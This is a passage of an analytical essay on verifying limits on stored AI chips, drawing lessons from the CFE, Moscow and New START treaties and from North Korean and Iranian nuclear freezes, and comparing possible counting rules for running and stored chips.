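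A member could decommission some equipment and stop counting it before destroying it. *Article IX*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of that article, explains that this let armies bring in new tanks without first scrapping the old ones. The treaty allowed each member to have at most 250 items awaiting disposal, or 1% of its holdings if that was more, and no more than 200 of them could be tanks, armoured vehicles or artillery.

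The baseline caused the serious trouble. Each member had to eliminate the difference between its declared holdings, at signature or at entry into force, and its agreed ceiling. The declaration covered only equipment inside the treaty area. For example, a country with 20,000 tanks in Europe and a ceiling of 13,000 would have to eliminate 7,000. If it first moved 5,000 tanks across the Urals, it would have to eliminate only 2,000 and would still own the 5,000 it had moved.

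Before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was signed in November 1990, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals. The treaty wasn't yet in force and didn't cover Siberia, so the move broke no rule, but Western governments saw it as an evasion of what they had negotiated. Moscow also assigned some equipment in Europe to coastal defence and naval infantry units, and claimed that this equipment no longer counted towards the limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, however, the counting rule covers every item of a limited type in the treaty's area, whichever organisation holds it, unless the treaty expressly makes an exception.

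In June 1991 the Soviet government settled both matters. It accepted that the coastal and naval equipment fell under the limits, and it pledged to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995. These 14,500 items were only part of what it had moved, and the pledge was political, not legally binding. Three decades later Russia refitted large numbers of stored Soviet tanks for its war in Ukraine, some of them from depots east of the Urals. It left the treaty altogether in 2023.

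The storage rules, which covered fences, gates and notices, were sound as written, but they applied only to equipment that was in the area on the day of the count. A limit on chips would have the same problem if owners could ship chips to a data centre in a third country before the baseline declaration.

### The Moscow Treaty (2002)

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, in May 2002. It required each country to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic nuclear warheads by the end of 2012. The Arms Control Association, a US group, reported at the time that the text had fewer than 500 words, while the 1991 START treaty was several hundred pages long.

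Bush sent the Moscow Treaty to the Senate with a letter from Colin Powell, his Secretary of State, on how the United States would count warheads. In the letter, printed in the U.S. Senate's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002), Powell explains that the limit covered "operationally deployed" warheads, meaning those on missiles in their launchers, on bombers, or in the weapons stores of bomber bases, excluding a small number of spares.

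Under this definition, a warhead's location mattered more than its condition. A bomb in a bunker at a bomber base counted, but the same bomb stopped counting if a crew drove it to a central depot. Powell put the reduction at nearly two-thirds, and the United States planned to achieve much of it by taking warheads off missiles and away from bomber bases. The treaty did not limit stored warheads or require either side to dismantle any. Under such a rule, the two invented countries' cuts would count as equal.

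Arms-control groups and several senators objected that a country could undo such a cut by returning the warheads to their missiles. Some also worried about theft, because the treaty let Russia store thousands of surplus warheads instead of dismantling them.

Critics also objected to the treaty's dates. Both countries had to reach the limit by 31 December 2012, and the treaty expired on the same day unless they extended it, so the limit might apply for only one day. The treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START, which were due to end in December 2009, three years before the deadline. Either country could withdraw on three months' notice.

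The US government openly wanted the reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, it rejected any limit or counting rule that would have required eliminating warheads and delivery vehicles taken out of service, because it wanted to be able to restore warheads "if conditions warranted". In his letter, Bush wrote that Russia was "a friend", not an enemy. He argued that each side should be free to decide how to respond to future security challenges, and that detailed regulation belonged to a time of mutual suspicion.

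That argument looks weaker now, but officials also made a stronger one, pointing out that Russia could still manufacture warheads in quantity while the United States had lost the capacity to do so. If both countries destroyed their surplus warheads, only Russia could replace them. A government at that disadvantage has a reason to prefer storage even if it has no plans to cheat. Export controls could put a country at the same disadvantage with chips.

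### New START (2010–2026)

The original START, by contrast, treated nearly every launcher (the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires a missile) as if it held a missile until the owner eliminated it. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, lists some odd results. Silos that the US Air Force had emptied still counted as deployed. So did 96 tubes on four submarines that the US Navy had converted to other uses, even though those tubes could no longer hold a ballistic missile. Some missiles in storage bunkers counted as deployed while others beside them didn't.

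New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, counted what was really there. It had three limits for each side:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together;
- 1,550 deployed warheads.

Negotiators added the 800 limit during the talks, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The State Department bureau says it was meant to limit each side's ability to "break out" of the treaty by restricting how many empty launchers and idle bombers it could hold ready for use. A country with the full 700 deployed could have at most 100 more in reserve. The 800 limit includes test launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

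| Item | Original START | New START: 700 limit | New START: 800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo with a missile in it | Deployed | The missile counts | The silo counts |
| Empty silo | Usually deployed | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Empty tube on a submarine under long overhaul | Deployed | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Missile in a storage bunker | Sometimes deployed | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
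| Submarine tube converted so that it can't launch a missile | Deployed | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The treaty's three limits did not cover stored missiles or stored warheads. The treaty did limit launchers, which a stored missile would need before anyone could fire it. Launchers are large, hard to hide and slow to build. The parties also had to notify each other whenever they put a missile into a launcher or took one out, and every missile had its own identifying number in a shared database.

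Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* notes that each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it can carry many more. The parties knew this figure was wrong but accepted it because it was easy to apply.

The US government's article-by-article analysis, in a copy held by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, sets out mostly concrete rules for elimination. To eliminate a solid-fuelled missile, the owner could blow up its first stage, or burn out the fuel and then cut the casing in two or make a hole in it at least a metre across. The owner could also wash out the fuel and then crush, flatten or halve the casing. To eliminate a bomber, a crew could cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, as long as the cut was at a point "obviously not an assembly joint". This condition matters because mechanics can reassemble an aircraft that has only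 been taken apart at its joints. The pieces then had to lie in the open, visible to satellites, for 60 days.

The rules for conversion were looser. An owner could convert a launcher or bomber by making it incapable of using the weapons the treaty limited, as long as the other party could confirm the result. The owner could use a procedure from the treaty or devise a new one. The other party could then ask questions about the new procedure in a joint commission and request a demonstration, but the owner didn't have to wait for its approval. *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) calls these provisions "far less demanding" than those of the original START. They were also cheaper, and they let both militaries keep submarines and aircraft that had other uses.

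The limits took effect in February 2018, seven years after the treaty entered into force. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Russia's foreign ministry replied that it couldn't confirm that 56 Trident submarine tubes and 41 B-52H bombers were incapable of nuclear use. The US Navy had disabled four tubes on each of 14 submarines but left the tubes in place, and Russian officials complained that it could restore them. Counting those 97 launchers and bombers would have raised the American total to 897. The United States maintained that its procedures met the treaty's requirements. While the treaty was still in force, the Carnegie Endowment noted that Russia had not accepted the submarine conversions as valid.

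Each government could defend its position under the treaty's text. The text required that a converted tube be unable to launch a missile, and a disabled tube met that requirement. But it set no standard for how long the owner would need to repair the tube, and it named no one to decide whether a new procedure was good enough if the two sides disagreed.

Later events gave the Russian worry some support. In 2025 the US Congress set aside money to modify submarine tubes so they could take missiles again, and barred the government from committing it before March 2026. New START expired in February 2026, at the end of its single five-year extension. This suggests that the converted tubes had always been closer to storage than to elimination. It does not prove that the United States broke the treaty, since the tubes may well have been incapable of launching anything while it was in force.

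### How chips differ from ships, tanks and missiles

The most obvious difference between AI chips and the weapons limited by past treaties is their number. The Washington treaty listed 70 ships by name, and New START allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025.

A small percentage error is more dangerous when the total is large. If inspectors miscounted an alliance's 20,000 tanks by 1%, they would miss 200, which wouldn't change the balance of power in Europe. If a country had 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors missed 1%, 100,000 would be unaccounted for, enough to finish the previous section's prohibited run in about 145 days. The error matters more after a deep cut. If the country destroyed 90% of the chips inspectors knew about, the missing 100,000 would equal about a tenth of its remaining legal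 stock.

Chips are also small. New START's inspectors could rely partly on satellites, because a bomber with its wing cut off is visible from space. Neither a shredded chip nor an intact one in a warehouse is visible that way. The CFE's fence and three gates worked because a tank has to leave through a gate and is hard to mistake for anything else. A lorry can carry several hundred H100s still in their servers, and it looks like any other lorry from outside.

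New START's focus on launchers suggests one way around this. For stored chips, the closest equivalent to a launcher is a hall with enough power and cooling to run them. Like launchers, these halls are large and slow to build. The comparison is imperfect because a missile silo has only one purpose, while a data hall may process hospital records one month and carry out a forbidden training run the next.

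The biggest difference between stored weapons and stored chips may be that chips have civilian value. A tank earns its owner nothing, whether or not it is in storage. A million H100s would cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, and customers would pay to use them. Every month in storage costs the owner revenue, so companies and their customers, as well as generals, have reason to push for the chips' release. Destruction is also harder to accept, because a government that shreds working chips gives up something its economy could use, whereas one that cuts up a surplus bomber saves the cost of maintaining it.

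Conversion to civilian use is also harder to define for AI chips than for tanks. The CFE treaty allowed states to convert tanks into bulldozers, and anyone could see that a converted tank had no gun. The same AI chip can help design a medicine or train a banned model without any physical alteration, depending on the software it runs.

For this reason, the treaties on nuclear material may be a closer match in some respects than the treaties on missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a study of how far nuclear inspections could serve as a model, lists nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the likely similarities between the two fields. Countries with nuclear power stations keep material that could be made into bombs with enough further work. They declare how much they have and where it is, and international inspectors check the declarations.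 Baker also thinks worries about secrecy are manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But he expects governments to be less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than they were for nuclear weapons, at least while they treat AI security as a fairly low priority.

Finally, chips lose their commercial value much faster than weapons lose their military value. The Washington treaty assumed that a battleship would serve for twenty years, and the US Air Force still flies B-52Hs that Boeing built in the early 1960s. AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. Owners of ageing chips therefore have less to lose by destroying them, and might agree to it more readily than a navy agreed to scrap a new battleship. They would also tend to offer their oldest chips first, just as many of the ships on the Washington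 scrapping lists were already old.

Fast turnover also makes the timetables of past treaties too slow for AI chips. The CFE members had 40 months to complete their reductions. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 21 times as large after 40 months. It would grow almost fourfold even in the eighteen months allowed by the Washington treaty. Stocks of tanks and battleships did not grow at anything like that rate while those treaties' reductions were under way.

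## What happened to stored nuclear equipment when agreements failed?

North Korea and Iran both agreed to take nuclear equipment out of service and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitor it. Both later brought much of it back into use. The dates in these two cases are evidence of how long sealed, stored, disabled and wrecked equipment stays out of use once a government changes its mind.

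A country can make bomb material in two ways. It can run uranium fuel rods in a reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium, and then chemically separate the plutonium in a reprocessing plant. Or it can enrich uranium by passing uranium gas through linked groups of centrifuges, called cascades, which raise the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7% to about 90%.

Negotiators distinguish between freezing, disabling and dismantling a nuclear plant. Freezing means stopping work and leaving the equipment intact, usually under seal. Disabling means removing or cutting parts so that a restart takes longer. Dismantling means taking the plant apart for good. A frozen plant resembles a data centre switched off in place, while a disabled one is more like a data centre whose owner has removed the network cables and stored them.

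### North Korea's freeze, 1994 to 2002

In October 1994 North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, which provided for a freeze first and dismantlement later, according to an IAEA fact sheet. The freeze covered five facilities. Three of them, at Yongbyon, formed a working plutonium line: a fuel rod plant, a small reactor and a reprocessing plant. The other two were larger reactors still under construction.

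IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years and saw no reprocessing. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 1998 report from the US Congress's audit office, found that the IAEA was confident that work at all five facilities had stopped. But the IAEA had no safeguards on the reprocessing plant's liquid waste tanks, so it couldn't be sure that nobody was removing or altering the contents.

The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how monitoring ended in under three weeks. On 12 December 2002, North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. On 21 December, it began cutting the seals itself, starting at the reactor. The next day it cut those on a pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, and by 24 December it was cutting seals at the reprocessing plant. The last inspectors left on 31 December.

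North Korea told the inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months. It later announced that it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of June 2003, according to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011). If so, it had new plutonium about 200 days after its letter. The inspectors reported the broken seals at once, giving other governments about half a year's warning, but none of them stopped the work. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

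Eight years without proper upkeep ruined some of the frozen equipment, though nobody had set out to destroy it. Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist, visited in February 2008 and described its condition in an account printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). One stage of the fuel plant had decayed so badly during the freeze that its operators had abandoned the building and put together a makeshift replacement nearby, which could handle only small quantities. Hecker also judged that the two unfinished reactors were beyond saving.

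The freeze also had a baseline problem like the one with Soviet tanks. The IAEA later reported that some key parts of the fuel line had been removed from the buildings before the freeze began.

### Disablement and the cooling tower

North Korea shut Yongbyon down again in July 2007, under an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. At first this was just another freeze, and slides from that year, posted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describe the sealed plants as "readily reversible". A few months later, North Korean workers began to disable them under American supervision.

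Hecker gives the working definition of disablement as making a restart "more difficult, but not impossible". North Korea counted twelve steps and had completed ten by his visit. The United States used a slightly different list of eleven steps and considered eight done.

| Facility | Main disablement steps | Estimated time to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel plant | Remove three dissolving tanks, seven conversion furnaces, two casting furnaces and eight lathes | Close to a year to restore enough of the plant to prepare stored fuel |
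| Reactor | Cut pipes in the outer cooling loop; strip the wooden interior of the cooling tower; unload 8,000 fuel rods; remove the control-rod drives | A year for the tower's interior, according to the chief engineer; Hecker thought much less |
| Reprocessing plant | Cut two of four steam lines; remove the machinery that brings in and cuts up fuel rods | A matter of months |

All the removed equipment went into storage. Hecker estimated that restarting the whole complex would take 6 to 12 months, or 12 to 18 if North Korea finished unloading the reactor and gave up its unused fuel. The agreement also barred maintenance, so a restart would become harder the longer the plants stood idle. A 2007 paper from the United States Institute of Peace had called a maintenance ban important because North Korea had restarted its plants so fast in 2003.

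North Korea never gave up the unused fuel. When the inspectors last saw the site, in April 2009, North Korea still had about 2,000 unused fuel rods and enough other uranium to make up the rest of a full reactor load, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2013).

In June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower in front of television cameras. Workers had stripped out the interior months before, so the explosion destroyed little more than a shell.

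The agreement broke down over the following year. In September 2008 North Korea announced that it had stopped disabling the reactor, and analysts expected full restoration to take at least several months (PBS, 2008). North Korea reversed some of the disablement that autumn and then resumed unloading fuel, according to slides posted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022). About 6,000 of the 8,000 rods were out by then.

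In April 2009, North Korea expelled the inspectors after the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch. Ten days after they left Yongbyon, it announced that it had begun reprocessing, a claim nobody could check with the inspectors gone. Hecker had expected repairs to the disabled reprocessing plant to take months, but North Korea may have done much of the work the previous autumn.

The reactor stayed off for much longer. It shut down in July 2007, and the first outward sign of a restart was steam in a satellite image of 31 August 2013, which 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) analysed. The loss of the cooling tower does not explain those six years well, because North Korea never rebuilt it and instead connected the reactor to a new pump-house that used river water. Hecker had warned in 2008 that the operators might find another way to get rid of the heat, and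 North Korea had already helped Syria build a similar river-cooled reactor. The first steam appeared only five months after North Korea announced the restart on 2 April 2013.

Losing the cooling tower left the reactor dependent on river cooling, which had two lasting effects. BusinessWorld's *NK appears to have restarted nuclear reactor* reports that, according to 38 North at the time, floods in 2020 may have damaged pump-houses linked to the site. River cooling also made the reactor harder to monitor from outside, because steam from the tower had been one of the signs that it was running.

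By 2013 North Korea also had a second route to a bomb, through uranium enrichment. In November 2010 it showed Hecker and other visitors a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, in a building that had belonged to the disabled fuel plant. Its officials said that construction had started in April 2009, straight after the inspectors left. After the conversion, the reactor needed a new source of fuel, and 38 North's *Major Development* (2013) identified new buildings at Yongbyon that seemed to serve that purpose. But three years of shutdown and disablement on the plutonium side had not prevented North Korea from building a uranium plant.

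### Iran's stored centrifuges and filled reactor vessel

Iran's 2015 deal with six world powers and the European Union combined storage, conversion, disabling and destruction. Iran had roughly 19,000 centrifuges installed. It kept 5,060 of its oldest type, the IR-1, at its main plant at Natanz, and 1,044 at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Iran stored the other 13,000 or so, along with their pipework, in a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. Most were there by January 2016, and the IAEA (2017) confirmed a year later that the surplus from Fordow was there too.

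Other steps were harder to reverse. At a pilot plant in Natanz, workers removed the rotors from one cascade and injected epoxy resin into its pipes, according to the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016). At Arak, where Iran was building a reactor that could have made plutonium, workers removed the core vessel and filled its openings with concrete. Iran also diluted or exported most of its enriched uranium. US officials estimated at the time that the deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

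The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year and then dropped them one by one, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022).

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Iran's stock of enriched uranium passed the deal's limit |
| 8 July 2019 | Iran enriched beyond the permitted 3.67%, to as much as 5% |
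| November 2019 | Enrichment resumed at Fordow |
| 4 January 2021 | Enrichment reached 20% |
| 23 February 2021 | Iran stopped giving the IAEA the extra access and data that the deal required |
| 17 April 2021 | Enrichment reached 60% |
| 9–11 June 2022 | The IAEA removed its monitoring equipment at Iran's request |

Fordow is the best test of what happens when machines are left in place. Its 1,044 centrifuges formed six cascades. Under the deal, two stood idle, two spun without uranium, and Iran converted two to make stable isotopes, which have civilian uses. By January 2020, two months after work resumed there, all six were enriching uranium. The conversion to isotope production had consisted largely of disconnecting a feed pipe. The deal had also required Iran to remove the pipes that could link cascades for higher enrichment. In January 2021, Iran linked all six in pairs and began producing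 uranium enriched to 20%.

The fate of the machines in the storage hall is less clear. By 2016 Iran had moved all its IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced type, there. Six cascades of IR-2ms were enriching uranium at Natanz by the end of August 2022, but those machines could have come from the hall or been newly built. Iran had added only six cascades of IR-1s at the plant, or about 1,000 machines. Unless it used the other stored IR-1s as spares, most of them probably never ran again. Iran preferred newer types such as the IR-6, which it had been testing on a small scale in 2016 and was running in whole cascades by 2022. A country with a warehouse of H100s might also prefer newer chips if it could get them.

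The epoxy put the pilot plant out of use only temporarily. Iran was running centrifuges on all six of the plant's lines by August 2022, so it must have replaced or bypassed the ruined pipes.

The Arak vessel stayed out of service. In August 2022, more than six years after workers filled it with concrete, the IAEA verified that Iran had not resumed construction to the original design, though work on the site was continuing to a new one. This is the best record of any measure in the two countries, but the concrete may be only part of the reason, because enrichment gave Iran a quicker way to get bomb material. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, claimed on television that Iran had quietly bought spare tubes for the vessel. If he was telling the truth, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of a part without knowing that Iran had replacements.

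Iran's breakout time ended up shorter than it had been before the deal. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that it had fallen from about twelve months in 2018 to about twelve days. Returning equipment was only part of the reason. By August 2022 Iran had 3,941 kg of enriched uranium, nineteen times the limit, and most of the work of making bomb-grade uranium goes into the early stages of enrichment. (Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, so later events say little about storage.)

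### What happened when the cameras went

Inspectors rarely recount a whole store. They count it once and then use seals and cameras to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that nobody has moved or used anything. From February 2021 the cameras in Iran went on recording, but Iran kept the data instead of giving it to the IAEA. The IAEA was supposed to use the data later to fill the gap in its record if the nuclear deal was revived.

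In June 2022 Iran had the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) remove 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems. About 40 cameras required by Iran's ordinary inspection agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the chance of reconstructing the record was now "very, very small". The IAEA (2022) reported that an earlier loss of data had already made it impossible to fully reconstruct how many rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge, Iran had made since February 2021.

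Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants. On 31 August 2022 they counted 46 cascades in operation at Natanz's main plant. But they couldn't tell whether the stored centrifuges were still in storage, or how many new ones Iran was making. The IAEA (2022) reported that two months before the cameras were removed, it had unsealed machines at a new Natanz workshop so that Iran could use them to make rotor tubes and bellows.

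The agency expected "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's centrifuge inventory even if Iran returned to the deal and handed over every record. Chip inspectors could face the same problem, since they might keep good figures for running data centres but lose track of the warehouses. A later agreement would then need a new baseline declaration from a government that could have spent months or years moving its stock.

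### How far the two cases apply to chips

Monitored storage gave warning in both countries but did not stop either from resuming its nuclear program. For chips, the warning could be much shorter. North Korea needed about 200 days to get plutonium from its stored rods, and governments did not manage to stop it in that time. In the earlier example of a 90% cut with a ten-day restoration, the forbidden training run took 23 days, so governments would have only about three weeks to stop it.

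The cooling tower and the Arak vessel suggest that the choice of which part to destroy matters a great deal. A river and a pump can carry away heat as a cooling tower does, but the vessel was a specialised component for one reactor. Wrecking the chillers in a data hall would be like demolishing the tower, while shredding the processors would be closer to filling the vessel with concrete. However, filling the Arak vessel did not stop enrichment at Natanz, and shredding one set of chips would not affect another set elsewhere.

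Engineers kept their expertise in every case, and some added to it. North Korea's engineers restarted a reactor that had been off for six years and found a new way to cool it. Iran's engineers came back with better centrifuges, partly because the deal had let them continue limited research. AI developers would probably improve their algorithms in the same way if an agreement stored their chips but didn't restrict their research.

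Two cases are too few to show how often stored equipment returns to use, and these two are a biased sample because both agreements failed. The sample leaves out cases like Libya, which sent its centrifuge equipment to the United States in 2004 and never got it back. The two cases also don't show whether storage made the failures more likely. Both governments had disputes with the United States that had little to do with centrifuge storage, and either might have refused an agreement that required destruction from the start.

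The dates reflect political decisions as well as engineering work. Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal before it exceeded any limit, and then spaced out its steps while it bargained. North Korea left its reactor off for almost six years before announcing a restart. Neither delay shows much about how long the work had to take. The short intervals after a decision are better evidence of restoration time, such as the five months North Korea needed to get its reactor producing steam again.

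## Which counting rules would tell lasting cuts from reversible ones?

Nobody appears to have published an AI agreement with a full rule for counting stored chips. MIRI's draft treaty and a US export rule of November 2026 come close enough to be useful. The treaty defines which groups of chips a government must declare, and the export rule sets the amount of computing power above which suppliers need a licence. Neither limits how many chips a country may hold, so neither needs a rule for how much a switched-off chip should count.

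### What the existing texts count

The draft by Scher and colleagues bases its rules on the "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a TPP of 253,184) or more memory (1,280 gigabytes). The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s exceed the memory threshold but ten H100s don't. Within 120 days, governments would have to place every covered cluster in a declared facility and provide a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days.

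The definition of a cluster includes chips that are simply in the same place, even if they aren't running or wired together, so 17 H100s in crates would seem to qualify. Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. Owners couldn't destroy chips unobserved, and they would need permission to salvage or resell the parts. This is the closest either text comes to a counting rule for stored chips, but it only determines which chips inspectors keep tracking, so a country could have ten million chips in declared halls and still comply.

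The draft can do without a ceiling because it bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a low limit. At 40% of peak speed, a million H100s could in theory reach it in about 40 minutes, and the 100,000 left after a 90% cut would need about seven hours. No plausible cut in the number of chips would give other governments time to react to such a run, so the draft relies on inspectors monitoring what the running chips do. The size of the stock matters more if an agreement permits much larger runs or aims to limit the total amount of AI in use.

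The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explain the choice of 16 H100s as the threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts requiring approval, and two years to reach 10^24. Few individuals own that many. MIRI expects that data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and that those with 10,000 probably would be too. It is unsure about 1,000 and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100. The threshold is well inside that last range, and MIRI adds that the technical body might have to lower it to 8.

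Smaller groups of chips could stay outside declared facilities. A thousand offices with 16 H100s each would together have 16,000, and anyone who gathered these in one hall could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about two days. The draft forbids owners from splitting clusters to stay under the threshold or rotating chips among sites, and asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales.

The US rule measures the computing power that a data centre supplies to particular customers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across several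 linked ones, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is equivalent to about 758 H100s, or 47 times MIRI's threshold.

Chips that don't serve a restricted customer don't count toward this total, however many the data centre has. If the operator later starts serving such a customer and crosses the threshold, it needs a licence then, even for chips it installed long before. This rule makes sense for an export control, because the restricted company doesn't control the idle chips and the operator can refuse to rent them out. It would work badly between two rival governments, because the owner of the idle chips is the party that might cheat.

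The same agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had previously tried two other measures. One regulation barred certain approved companies from placing more than 25% of the AI computing power they owned, including that of parent and subsidiary firms, outside a list of countries. A licence exemption allowed shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP, or 1,700 H100s, to each recipient per calendar year. The exemption capped yearly shipments but not total holdings, so a recipient that bought the maximum for five years would have had 8,500 H100s. Both provisions belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US government never enforced. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the November rule removed them. In less than two years, the US government had written rules for chips owned, chips shipped and computing power supplied, and none of them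 treated chips in storage differently from other chips.

### Four rules and two countries

Suppose Country A and Country B each start with 1,000,000 running H100-equivalents. A switches off 600,000. B destroys 400,000 and keeps the other 600,000 running. Negotiators are considering a limit of 500,000 on active chips, a limit of 800,000 on active and switched-off chips combined, or both limits.

The easiest rule to write would count only running chips. A then has 400,000 and B has 600,000, so A has made the deeper cut, and only A is under the active limit. B gets the same credit for shredding its 400,000 chips as it would for turning them off, so this rule gives governments no reason to destroy chips.

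The limit on running chips also has to apply at every moment, and inspectors have to be able to check it between visits. If it applied to the monthly average, A could run all million chips for 14.5 days, finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier examples, and leave the chips off for the rest of the month. Its average would be about 480,000 chips, which is inside the limit.

A stricter rule counts every chip until someone has verified its destruction, much as the Washington treaty counted battleships. Under this rule, A has 1,000,000 chips and B has 600,000, so only B is under the total limit, and A gets no credit for the 600,000 chips it has switched off. But A could switch them back on tomorrow without changing its count, so a total limit alone gives nobody a reason to leave chips off. The rule also gives an owner as much credit for shredding 50,000 dead chips as for shredding 50,000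 good ones. MIRI's draft accepts this drawback because the alternative is to trust the owner to say which chips are dead.

With both limits in force, neither country complies. A has too many chips in total and has to destroy 200,000 of its stored ones. B has too many chips running and has to switch off 100,000.

| | Running | Stored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A now | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
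| Country A in compliance | 400,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Country B now | 600,000 | 0 | 600,000 |
| Country B in compliance | 500,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |

The weakness of the two-limit rule is the reserve it permits. After complying, A still has as many chips in storage as it has running. If the stored chips are in servers that were switched off and left in the same halls, A can double its computing power within days. The CFE treaty dealt with this problem by defining a storage site in detail, down to the height of its fence. Without a similar definition, the rule treats a chip in a switched-off server the same as a chip in a crate 500 kilometres from the nearest suitable building.

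### Weighting chips by restoration time

A fourth rule would give each stored chip a weight between 0 and 1, based on how soon it could run again. The formula below is an illustration, and no treaty or published proposal is known to use it.

Let H be the warning period, the time that other governments need to notice a breach and respond. A chip that is running when the breach begins can work for the whole of H. A chip with a restoration time of t can work only for what is left, H − t. As a share of the warning period, that is

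(H − t) ÷ H = 1 − t/H

A chip that takes longer than H to restore contributes nothing, and the formula shouldn't give it a negative weight, so

w = max(0, 1 − t/H)

A country's weighted count is its running chips plus each stored chip multiplied by its weight. With H at 12 months, a chip that takes a week to restore has a weight of about 0.98, and one that takes six months has a weight of 0.5. Country A's count is then

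400,000 + 600,000 × 0.98 ≈ 988,000 if restoration takes a week

400,000 + 600,000 × 0.5 = 700,000 if restoration takes six months

B's count is 600,000 in both cases, provided it can't replace the destroyed chips within the year. The next table gives the results under all four rules.

| Rule | Country A | Country B | Who complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running chips only, limit 500,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | A |
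| Every chip until verified destruction, limit 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | B |
| Both limits together | 400,000 running, 1,000,000 in total | 600,000 running, 600,000 in total | Neither |
| Weighted total, limit 800,000, restoration in a week | 988,000 | 600,000 | B |
| Weighted total, limit 800,000, restoration in six months | 700,000 | 600,000 | Both |

Under the weighted rule, A gets under 800,000 if its stored chips take at least four months to restore, and it matches B at eight months. This is the only one of the four rules that gives A a reason to make its storage slower to reverse, for example by moving servers out of their halls or giving up their electricity. But it doesn't limit running chips, so B complies while running all 600,000 of its chips. To cap current activity as well, an agreement would have to keep the 500,000 limit, which B would exceed.

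The result depends heavily on H.

| Warning period H | A's count if restoration takes a week | A's count if restoration takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 860,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 months | 954,000 | 400,000 |
| 12 months | 988,000 | 700,000 |
| 24 months | 994,000 | 850,000 |

A stored chip should count more against its owner the more slowly other governments would respond. With six-month storage, A complies if the treaty assumes a one-year response but is in breach if the treaty assumes a two-year response. A government with many stored chips would therefore argue for a short H, and might support its case by promising inspectors quick access.

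H also has to suit the breach that the parties fear most. Suppose again that A's stored chips take six months to restore. A's running chips alone would finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 36 days, while B, with 600,000 running, would need only 24. B stays ahead in total computing for the first nine months, until A's restored chips make up the difference. Setting H at 12 months therefore gives A the higher count, which is right for a year-long project but misleading for a month-long one. If the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is the main worry, H should be about a month, and chips that need six months to restore should get no weight.

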